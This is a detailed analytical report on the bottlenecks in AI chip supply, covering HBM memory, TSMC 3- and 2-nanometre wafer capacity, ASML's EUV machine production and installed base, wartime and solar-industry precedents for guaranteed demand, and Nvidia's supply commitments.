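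The three makers do not report HBM sales consistently. SK Hynix said HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron's HBM sales rose from just over $1 billion in the quarter ending February 2025 to nearly $2 billion in the quarter ending August 2025. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks in December 2024 to Chinese companies, which were stocking up before American export controls took effect.

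Those controls then gave American designers a larger share of the supply. The four largest increased their spending on HBM 2.6x, from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while the market grew only 1.9x. Their spending outgrew the market because their share of it rose from about 66% to 90%, and a 90% share cannot rise by that much again.

HBM is still a small part of the memory industry when measured in bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, about 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Total DRAM demand is therefore about 396 billion gigabits, of which HBM accounts for about 35 billion gigabits (4.3 billion gigabytes), or 9%.

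Growth in bits is harder to estimate. Epoch AI cites a price of $12 to $15 a gigabyte for an older generation of HBM. If the average in 2025 was similar, the $35 billion market amounted to 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes, and the 2026 figure is 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. Much of that increase goes into more memory per chip instead of more chips. An Nvidia B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, 3.6 times as much as the 80 gigabytes in an H100.

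HBM takes up far more of the industry's wafers than of its bits. If b is HBM's share of bits, and each bit of HBM uses r times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, then

HBM's share of wafers = r × b / (r × b + 1 − b)

With b at 8.75% and r at 3, HBM uses 22% of DRAM wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect r to reach nearly 4 with HBM4, which makers are introducing in 2026, and to rise further with the next version. If r were 4 and b stayed the same, HBM would use 28% of DRAM wafers.

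### New memory fabs or converted lines?

Most of the growth in HBM so far has come from using wafers that could have gone to ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues report that DRAM makers are still adding wafer capacity, but that most of the new capacity goes to HBM. Like TSMC, memory makers are short of cleanroom space. SEMI expects total memory capacity to rise only about 2% in 2027, so new fabs can contribute little before 2028.

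Conversion could provide more HBM, but only with a large cut in ordinary memory. To raise HBM output by half without new fabs, makers would have to give up 14% of their ordinary DRAM if r is 3, and 19% if r is 4. The 27.7 billion gigabits that Chiam and colleagues compare with HBM demand equal 80% of it, but the wafers that make those bits would supply only 20% to 27% of HBM demand if switched to HBM. In their base case, consumer shipments fall just 10% to 15%. A 10% fall would free enough wafers to raise HBM output by 8% to 11%.

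Memory makers also have less reason than before to convert ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable, but the shortage has raised prices so much that by March 2026 ordinary DRAM's profit margins were close to or above HBM's. Chip designers would probably have to pay more for HBM to get more wafers, and the next round of price negotiations covers 2027. Conversion would also take away some memory that AI companies want, because AI servers need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera processor, which runs alongside its Rubin AI chips, has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

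### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue for each process by estimated wafer prices. By this estimate, TSMC shipped about 100,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres in the last quarter of 2024 and 133,000 a year later. Tom's Hardware puts 3-nanometre capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so growth was about 1.7x in 2024 and 1.3x in 2025. SemiAnalysis counts about 4% fewer wafers than Epoch AI in the last quarter of 2025, possibly because Epoch AI uses one fixed price.

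Combined shipments of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose by a factor of 1.3 during 2025, from 251,000 to 325,000 a month. This is close to the 25% annual growth that TSMC gives for its capacity in the two processes from 2022 to 2027. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in late 2025. It expects first-year capacity to be 45% above what the first version of its 3-nanometre process reached at the same stage. Tom's Hardware infers from this that capacity will be about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

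The next table uses late-2025 shipments as a stand-in for capacity and applies TSMC's stated growth rates of 1.25x a year for 3 and 5 nanometres and 1.7x for 2 nanometres.

| End of year | 3 and 5 nm (wafers a month) | 2 nm (wafers a month) | Total | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165,000 | – | 165,000 | – |
| 2025 | 325,000 | close to zero | 325,000 | 1.25x (over three years) |
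| 2026 | 405,000 | 90,000 | 495,000 | 1.5x |
| 2027 | 510,000 | 155,000 | 660,000 | 1.3x |

The 2026 jump is probably overstated, because some of TSMC's extra 3-nanometre wafers come from converted 5-nanometre lines. Still, growth of 1.3x a year from 2022 to 2026 is much faster than the growth of TSMC's total capacity, which the company told analysts in October has historically been a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

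### Why wafers grew more slowly than packaging

The starting sizes explain part of the difference. In 2025 TSMC's monthly shipments of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose by 74,000, more than twice the 32,500 it added in CoWoS, but the wafer business started the year almost seven times as large.

AI chip designers could also get more wafers without waiting for new fabs. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, or 1.8x growth a year. Its CoWoS capacity grows at almost exactly the same rate, as expected, since AI chips are nearly the only product that uses it. Total leading-edge capacity only triples over those years. Designers got most of their extra wafers by taking a larger share of the total, so until recently TSMC had little reason to expand its leading-edge fabs faster.

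TSMC's investment followed the chip market as a whole, which was weak after 2022. The company spent about $36 billion on plant and equipment in 2022 and about $30 billion in each of the next two years. Chiam and colleagues point out that its spending did not exceed the earlier peak until 2025, when it planned to spend $40 billion to $42 billion, according to Stock Alarm. The 2026 budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, about 1.5 times the 2025 figure. Fabs take two years or more to build, so the wafer shortage of 2026 partly reflects the low spending of 2023 and 2024.

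Wafer fabs also cost much more to expand than packaging lines. TSMC plans to spend 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. The advanced-process spending, at least $42 billion, pays for growth of perhaps 1.5x, while at most $13 billion covers nearly doubling CoWoS and all the other items in the second group. Leading-edge fabs also need EUV machines, and packaging lines don't.

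TSMC is cautious about customers' forecasts too. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth but that the total was too high, so the company marks it down. This caution is reasonable, because chipmakers mistook duplicate orders for real demand in 1974. TSMC now sends its own teams to check how far data centres have got and whether they will have power. Because it discounts its orders, TSMC will build less than its customers ask for, even when it could build more.

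### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI first estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Its later figures of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic dies differ partly because Epoch assumed that a chip's logic wafer is finished 10 weeks, rather than 16, before the chip is sold.

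Epoch AI starts from its estimates of how many chips of each type the four companies sold. It assigns each chip's materials to the quarter when a factory used them, and adds chips that were finished but unsold or still in production. It then converts the number of chips into wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For example, a million chips with one die each, 60 dies to a wafer, a 70% die yield and a 95% packaging yield would use about 25,000 wafers. Similar calculations give the number of CoWoS wafers and the amount of HBM, and dividing each by the world's supply gives the share used. Epoch AI uses ranges for uncertain figures, such as yields and prices, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from them.

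The exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast between logic and the other two inputs is far too large for that uncertainty to explain. Epoch AI's results are close to several analysts' estimates. For example, it estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. However, two of the sources used as checks, SemiWiki and TrendForce, also supplied the model's CoWoS capacity figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Epoch AI also leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so AI's total share of each input is higher than these figures.

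In 2025 most AI chips used 4- and 5-nanometre processes, and Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. In 2026 all the main families of AI chip began moving to 3 nanometres. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do Nvidia's new server processors and networking chips. Designers are now concentrating their demand on one process, after spreading it over two large ones.

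Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026. In late 2025, 3-nanometre wafers made up 41% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre shipments. If that proportion held in 2026, AI's 3-nanometre orders alone would account for about a quarter of the combined total, up from Epoch AI's figure of 10% for all AI orders in 2025. The comparison is rough because Chiam and colleagues count server processors and networking chips and Epoch AI does not.

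### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Taking wafers from phones and PCs can speed up AI chip production only until AI chips use nearly all of them. Suppose that 3-nanometre capacity starts at 100 units and grows 25% a year. AI's share is 60% in the first year and 86% in the second, as Chiam and colleagues estimate for 2026 and 2027, and is assumed to stay at 95% after that.

| Year | 3 nm wafers | AI's share | AI wafers | Annual multiplier for AI |
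|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60% | 60 | – |
| 2027 | 125 | 86% | 108 | 1.8x |
| 2028 | 156 | 95% | 148 | 1.4x |
| 2029 | 195 | 95% | 186 | 1.25x |

The growth in AI wafers falls from 79% to 25% in two years, even though the fabs expand at the same rate throughout. Phone makers are moving to 2 nanometres, so designers could do the same there as before, but with less capacity left to take. If AI already has a quarter of advanced wafers, its share can rise at most fourfold, and at 1.45x a year it would reach 100% in under four years.

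Moving phone wafers to AI chips also helps only if chip designers can get the other inputs. In Chiam and colleagues' example, a quarter of 2026's 3-nanometre phone wafers go to Rubin, which would add 0.7 million processors. At 288 gigabytes each, these would need extra HBM equal to about 5% of what the industry expects to sell that year, and HBM makers have none to spare. Higher memory prices could still free more phone wafers, because they make phones more expensive, which lowers sales and leads phone makers to cancel some of their logic wafers.

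### The position in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of its wafer revenue (郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*), up from 23% a year earlier (TSMC (2025)). Total revenue rose 41% to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both years, revenue from 3-nanometre wafers doubled, while revenue from 5-nanometre wafers rose only about 7%. Part of the increase probably came from higher prices, but the pattern fits TSMC's account of moving 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. The 3-nanometre process can reuse 85% to 90% of those machines.

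TSMC's smartphone revenue is still growing, by 10% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 22%. Both groups of customers are also buying 2-nanometre wafers, whose share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% in one quarter.

At the October results call, TSMC said it would more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. It also announced another 3-nanometre fab, although it does not usually add capacity to a process once that process has reached its planned size. The new 3-nanometre fabs will open as follows:

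| Fab | Mass production begins |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (newly announced) | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Until the first of these opens, extra 3-nanometre wafers have to come from converted lines and from running existing ones better. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide and has sped up construction from an average of four fab phases a year to nine in 2025 and 2026. Most of this new capacity will not affect output before 2027.

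TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). On average, analysts expect it to spend $75 billion in 2027, about 1.2x as much as in 2026, and UBS expects $90 billion. In July the company said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight, though it said it had prepared early with its suppliers.

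All three inputs are now scarce. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in TSMC's two newest processes and in packaging. AI designers had taken almost all the world's HBM by late 2025. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said in October that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders while TSMC builds capacity.

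## Production of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, said in October 2026 that the machines it plans to build in 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet its customers' demand. That month, TSMC also described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

### What the machines do

A lithography machine prints the pattern of a chip onto a wafer, one layer at a time. The fab coats the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light. The machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the wafer from a stencil-like mask, and other tools etch or fill the printed lines before the next layer. Finer lines need light with a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which fabs still use for coarser layers.

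A fab can print a fine layer with DUV light by multi-patterning, which splits the layer into several exposures with etching and other steps in between. This takes more machines, more time and more cleanroom space, and every extra step can add defects.

In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of which use EUV. He put the price of an EUV machine at $300 million to $400 million. He thinks that China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade, but that nobody else has anything comparable.

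### Shipments since 2016

The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Exceeds €9 Billion Sales in 2017*, and those for 2018 and 2019 from AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production*. All four are numbers of machines shipped. The figures for 2020 to 2025 are numbers of machines for which ASML recorded revenue, from ASML (2021) and ASML's *Financial performance*. The last three rows are plans from ASML (2026) and exclude "high-NA" machines, a newer and more expensive type that prints finer lines.

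| Year | EUV machines | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | – |
| 2017 | 10 | 2.5x |
| 2018 | 18 | 1.8x |
| 2019 | 26 | 1.4x |
| 2020 | 31 | 1.2x |
| 2021 | about 40 (estimate) | 1.3x |
| 2022 | about 42 (estimate) | 1.0x |
| 2023 | about 51 (estimate) | 1.2x |
| 2024 | 44 (2 high-NA) | 0.9x |
| 2025 | 48 (4 high-NA) | 1.1x |
| 2026 (expected) | about 65 | 1.5x (without high-NA) |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | 1.3x |
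| 2028 (under study) | about 110 | 1.3x |

The three estimates are based on ASML's EUV revenue, which was €6.3 billion in 2021, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Revenue reached €9.1 billion in 2023, 30% more than in 2022, according to Optics & Photonics News. The average machine sold for about €145 million in 2020 and €190 million in 2024, and the estimates assume the price rose evenly between those years.

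Sales of EUV machines grew 1.9x a year from 2016 to 2019, starting from only four machines, and 1.1x a year from 2019 to 2025. Limited supply caused part of the slowdown. ASML aimed to ship 20 machines in 2018 and 30 in 2019, but fell short both times. It blamed the 2019 shortfall on temporary supply constraints. AnandTech's forecasts of 35 machines in 2020 and 45 to 50 in 2021 were also too high. ASML's *2021 Annual Report* states that demand for its systems that year exceeded its production capacity. The drop in sales in 2024 looks more like a result of weak demand, since TSMC had cut its investment after 2022.

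Single-year figures are unreliable because ASML's shipments and recorded sales can differ by several machines. In the last quarter of 2022, it shipped 18 EUV machines and recorded revenue for 13 (AllMind, *ASML Q4 2022 Earnings Call*). A year later, it shipped 10 and again recorded revenue for 13 (AllMind, *Q4 2023 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*). ASML was shipping machines before completing its usual tests, and ASML (2023) estimated that this delayed about €3.1 billion of revenue from 2022 to 2023.

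Revenue from EUV machines also grows faster than the number of machines. In 2025, revenue rose 39%, to €11.6 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, but the number of machines rose only 9%. The average price had reached about €240 million, because newer models do more work and high-NA machines cost much more.

The machines have also become faster. ASML reached 125 wafers an hour in 2017. The 3600D model processes 160 an hour and its successor, the 3800E, 230, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Speed therefore grew about 1.08x a year over eight years, if ASML measured the speeds under similar conditions. The number of machines sold each year grew 1.09x a year from 2020 to 2025, so the combined wafer capacity of each year's new machines probably grew a little under 1.2x a year.

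### What limits output

Patel divides the machine into four main parts: the light source, the optics and two moving stages. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the source in San Diego. Inside it, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make the tin give off EUV light. Ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors, whose most important supplier is the German firm Carl Zeiss.

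Zeiss coats each mirror with many very thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or the curve can spoil the image. Patel thinks a machine contains about 18 such mirrors. Building 65 machines a year would therefore take about 1,200 mirrors, and building 110 would take about 2,000, which is still closer to craft work than to mass production. He also guesses that Zeiss employs fewer than a thousand people on this, all highly specialised, and that neither Zeiss nor other firms can train more people quickly.

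Zeiss's optics also differ between models. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company expects to use up its optics for the 3600D in 2026. From 2027 it will build only the newer models, so it cannot build the 3600D instead if the newer optics arrive late.

The two stages carry the mask and the wafer in opposite directions as the machine scans the pattern. According to Patel, each accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity, and successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. ASML builds and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many loads, then reassembles and retests it. This takes many months, so a machine that leaves the factory late in one year adds little to chip output until the next.

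ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and a shortage at any one of them can delay a machine. Patel says the chain has more than 10,000 companies, probably because he includes the suppliers' own suppliers. Money is a much smaller obstacle. ASML returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, while its spending on property, plant and equipment fell from €2.1 billion to €1.6 billion. It could have afforded to expand earlier, but chip equipment makers have been through many slumps and were wary of building too much.

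### The expansion plans

In March 2026, Patel estimated that ASML could make about 70 EUV machines that year and 80 in 2027. He estimated that it could make little more than 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion of its supply chain. He argued that ASML and its suppliers still did not believe in the scale of AI demand and were preparing for much less than AI companies wanted.

ASML has since raised its plans. In July it expected to ship about 65 low-NA machines (the standard type) in 2026, planned 30% more capacity for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Both increases would take it to about 110 machines in 2028, roughly Patel's figure for 2030. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that ASML could make both increases in its existing buildings by using its cleanrooms better. Dassen said that 85 machines in 2027 was a good match between what customers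 wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could do.

Three months later, however, Fouquet said that planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The campus should ease the shortage of space in later years.

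Patel was therefore too pessimistic about how soon ASML would respond, but right that a shortage of EUV machines was coming. The new plans could prove too optimistic, as those for 2018 to 2021 did. But ASML did speed up during 2026. It raised its sales forecast for the year from €34–39 billion in its annual report to €44–45 billion by October.

### Machines per gigawatt

Patel also calculated how many EUV machines AI chips need. He measured the chips in gigawatts, the electrical power of the data centres they fill. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through EUV exposure about 20 times:

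55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million exposures

Adding the other wafers brings the total to about 2 million. If the 5-nanometre wafers also needed 20 exposures each, the remainder works out at between four and five exposures for each DRAM wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

exposures per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

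Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines. By his figures, they cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion, so a higher price for EUV machines would hardly deter AI companies. If all 85 machines planned for 2027 were used to make AI chips, the industry could make about 24 more gigawatts of them each year.

The speed of 75 wafers an hour is the weakest number in this calculation. It is less than half the 160 that ASML gives for the 3600D and a third of the figure for the 3800E. Machines run slower in real production than their rated speed, partly because difficult layers need more light, but Patel also said that he ignored improvements in speed for simplicity. At 110 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 2.3 machines, which would raise the limit on AI chip production by almost half without changing how fast the limit grows.

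The same arithmetic gives the number of machines that other growth rates would require. SEMI projected in June 2025 that capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow by about 140,000 wafers a month each year. If each wafer needed 20 exposures, this would take about 57 machines a year, which ASML can supply, although memory makers also buy a large share of its output. At solar's growth rate of 1.5x a year, capacity would rise by 425,000 wafers a month in the first year, which would take about 170 machines, twice the 85 in ASML's plan for 2027. Even if every machine ran twice as fast as Patel's figure, chipmakers would need all 85 for logic wafers, leaving none for memory.

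### Why the installed base grows more slowly

Chip output depends on all the EUV machines in use, so a jump in shipments raises it only gradually. Patel put the installed base at 250 to 300 machines before the 2026 shipments. The middle of that range plus his estimate of 70 shipments in 2026 gives about 345 machines at the end of the year. The table shows how the base would grow with different numbers of shipments after 2026. In the first row, the figures for 2028 and 2029 are interpolated between Patel's estimates.

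| Shipments | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Installed at end of 2030 | Growth of installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's March estimate | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 705 | 1.20x a year |
| ASML's plan, then no growth | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 760 | 1.22x a year |
| 1.3x a year from 70 | 91 | 118 | 154 | 200 | 908 | 1.27x a year |
| 1.5x a year from 70 | 105 | 158 | 236 | 354 | 1,198 | 1.37x a year |

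If shipments grow 30% a year, the installed base of machines would grow 27% a year from 2026 to 2030. ASML would add machines equal to 26% of the base in 2027 and 28% in 2030, and this rate would approach 30% only if shipments kept growing that fast. Even if ASML expanded production at solar's rate of 50% a year, making five times as many machines in 2030 as in 2026, the base would grow only 37% a year.

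The starting figure of 345 may be slightly low. The shipment table adds up to about 314 machines by the end of 2025. If all of them were still in use, the base would be around 380 a year later, and growth in the third row would be 1.26x a year.

An installed base growing 1.27x a year would allow AI computing power to grow about 1.7x a year. This assumes that wafers keep needing the same number of exposures, that AI's share stays the same, and, as Dean assumes, that performance per unit of silicon grows 1.35x a year.

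### Ways round the limit

Chipmakers could make AI chips on older processes that don't need EUV. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with just over 1,000 trillion for the later B100, and that part of this gain came from better design. The interviewer guessed that TSMC has about as much capacity at 7 nanometres as at 3.

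Patel replied that the real gap is much larger. Large AI models run across many chips, up to 160 in one deployment he cited. Data moves between chips at about a terabyte a second, but within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, so spreading the same model over more, weaker chips wastes time and power. He thinks chipmakers might still make the weaker chips if computing became valuable enough. This would be a one-time gain from existing fabs. New DUV-only fabs would need more of ASML's most advanced DUV machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these in 2026, the same as in 2025. It plans a 30% increase for 2027 and is studying another for 2028.

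Memory makers could also go back to multi-patterning with DUV, which would free EUV machines for logic. But they are now moving toward EUV, because a single EUV exposure has become cheaper than DUV multi-patterning for the finest DRAM layers.

Faster machines help more. Dassen expects ASML's 2027 shipments, with 30% more machines, to add about 45% more wafer capacity than its 2026 shipments, because ASML will be selling faster models. Chipmakers are also buying upgrades for the machines they have. In a video interview about its second quarter, ASML (2026) said many of these upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install. If every machine in use at the end of 2026 ran at 160 wafers an hour and every later one at 230, total EUV capacity in the third row of the table would grow 1.35x a year instead of 1.27x. The actual gain from new models would be smaller because many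 of the machines in use are already 3800Es, though upgrades to the older machines would make up some of the difference.

High-NA machines could reduce the number of exposures, because they can print in one pass some layers that would otherwise need several. By July 2026, Intel was using them in volume production for some layers of its processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But ASML sold only four in 2025, and an analyst on its July call said TSMC considers them too expensive. Fouquet said they would have a cost advantage only once they were as mature as the standard machines. For now, exposures per wafer are rising in both logic and memory as chipmakers move to finer processes. Each wafer therefore takes more machine time, which offsets part of the gain in speed.

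The largest gain could come from using more of the machines for AI. Patel's figures suggest that many more EUV machines could be switched to AI, although he says phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up. He estimated that American data centres would add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would take about 70 machines, or a fifth of the 345, although many of the chips use older processes than Rubin does.

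If shipments grew 30% a year and every new machine were used for AI chips, while about 275 machines were still used for all other chips, as now, about 633 machines would be making AI chips at the end of 2030. They could make about 180 gigawatts of chips a year, nine times the 2026 figure, or growth of 1.7x a year. If performance per unit of silicon kept rising 1.35x a year, AI computing power would grow about 2.3x a year, slower than the 3.3x a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2022. By the end of 2030, 70% of the machines would be making AI chips, so further growth in that share would add little.

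## Who guaranteed the demand

ASML and its suppliers expanded late partly because they would have lost a great deal of money if they had added capacity and orders had then fallen sharply. Demand is guaranteed when someone other than the manufacturer agrees to take on that risk. The US government took on most of it for American war plants, and governments took on part of it for solar panels and batteries. A few private companies, above all Nvidia, now take on some of it for AI chips.

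### American war plants

American war plants cost roughly $25 billion between 1940 and 1945. The government paid about two-thirds of that, and about nine-tenths in the aircraft industry. At least $7 billion went through the Defense Plant Corporation, which the government set up in August 1940. The corporation owned buildings and machines and leased them to companies, often at a token rent if the government was buying everything the plant made. Companies could usually buy the plant after the war. If they didn't want it, the government bore the loss.

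From October 1940, companies that preferred to own their plants could deduct the cost of an approved plant from taxable profits over five years, instead of twenty or more. Suppose a plant cost $10 million and its owner paid tax at 80%, about the most any company paid from 1942. The deductions would save the owner $8 million within five years, compared with $2 million under a twenty-year write-off.

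For weapons whose cost nobody could predict, the military often used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. It paid the company's costs plus a fee agreed in advance, usually a few percent of the estimated cost. Because the fee was fixed, a company earned nothing extra by letting costs rise. When the military cancelled orders, it paid for finished and half-finished work. The government went further with synthetic rubber, spending about $700 million on plants, paying private companies a fee to run them, and selling them only in 1955.

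A guaranteed buyer did little for a factory that couldn't get metal. In early 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department's assistant secretary for air, warned that the aircraft programme needed more than 80% of the country's aluminium, and protested that the Navy was still using it for soda fountains and lockers. In March he reported that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it had enough aluminium. According to *The Production Record*, the Army Air Forces were satisfied with the distribution only after the Controlled Materials Plan took effect in the second quarter of 1943. Under this plan, officials allocated steel, copper and aluminium across the whole munitions programme.

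Large contractors got guaranteed demand first. In 1940 and much of 1941, many small firms that could have made aircraft parts stayed with civilian goods because they saw munitions work as a gamble. They changed their minds when civilian production shrank and government work became the surest way to get materials. The guarantee also affected what the large firms made. Manufacturers wanted a good record for delivering complete aircraft, so some neglected spare parts, and the Army had to insist that they clear the backlog by the end of 1942.

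Officials often misjudged how much they needed. They based their first aluminium plans on figures from Alcoa, then the country's only producer, and the figures turned out to be far too low. By the end of 1943 they had enough aluminium to cancel three new plants, and in 1944 they cut production for fear of a surplus. Early in 1945 they ran short again, and the Army released 1,000 soldiers to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee. Private buyers make mistakes like these too, but here the government paid for most of them.

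### Solar panels and batteries

European governments guaranteed the price of solar electricity, but panel makers still had to find their own customers. Germany's 2004 law gave owners of new solar installations between 45.7 and 57.4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the wholesale price of electricity. This let households and investors borrow against a known income, but they could buy panels from any manufacturer.

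Governments could also change the terms for new installations at short notice. Spain's generous tariff led investors to install about 2.7 GW in 2008, more than a third of the modules the world made that year. The government then limited new projects to about 0.5 GW a year, and investors installed very little there in 2009. Nobody had to compensate the manufacturers that had expanded to supply Spain for the sales they lost.

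China later created demand at home. From 2009 its Golden Sun programme paid at least half the cost of approved projects, and in 2011 the government introduced a national tariff of about 1 yuan ($0.15) per kilowatt-hour. The state also supported manufacturers. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank offered solar companies credit lines worth more than $30 billion, although they drew little of the money. Local governments gave them cheap land and tax rebates, and sometimes rescued them. In 2012 the city of Xinyu agreed to repay a 500 million yuan ($80 million) loan for LDK Solar, a large local employer.

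This support made it easier to build a factory and harder to close one, but nobody promised to buy the output, so manufacturers and their lenders bore most of the risk of unsold panels. Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013. Even so, China had two gluts. Solar is evidence that an industry can expand quickly without a guaranteed buyer, provided that plants are cheap and quick to build and many firms are willing to take the risk.

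Battery makers got support mainly through subsidies to car buyers. In the early 2010s China's central government paid up to 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) towards a battery-powered car, and its purchase subsidies continued through 2022. For several years it subsidized only cars with batteries from an approved list, which in practice kept Korean firms out. Chinese battery makers had a protected market but still had to compete with one another.

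### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

Cloud companies are the main source of demand for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand* puts their planned investment in 2026 at $725 billion. Some of this spending is for later years. Patel said in March that Google's budget of about $180 billion included deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centres for 2027.

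Such spending reaches chip factories as orders, and Nvidia has promised to buy further ahead than any other chip designer with public figures. The first two commitments in the table come from Fortune (2026), the April and July figures from Nvidia's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026), and the October figure from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Cost of revenue is what Nvidia spent on the products it sold that quarter, and the last column shows how long the commitments would last at that rate.

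| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Cost of revenue | Quarters of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | – | – |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

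Nvidia's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its costs roughly doubled. The commitments, now $390 billion, cover more than three years of purchases at the current rate, but they would last only about six and a half quarters if costs kept growing 20% a quarter, as they have recently.

Most of the commitments are for memory and manufacturing capacity. In March, Patel said Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers, which fits the jump in commitments between April and July. Memory has also become much more expensive, so the number of chips Nvidia has promised to buy has grown more slowly than the dollar value of its commitments.

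The terms matter as much as the totals. The table lists the terms that Nvidia published in its July filing and in a November announcement about its supply chain (Nvidia (2026)).

| Agreement | Amount | Length | Who pays, and who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity commitments | $279 billion (July) | 96% falls due by January 2029 | Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of it before placing firm orders, possibly at a cost |
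| Packaging by Amkor in Arizona and South Korea | Nearly $3 billion | Several years | Nvidia pays part in advance |
| Packaging by SPIL in Taiwan | Several billion dollars | New capacity by mid-2029 | Nvidia funds the expansion, and SPIL reserves the capacity for it |
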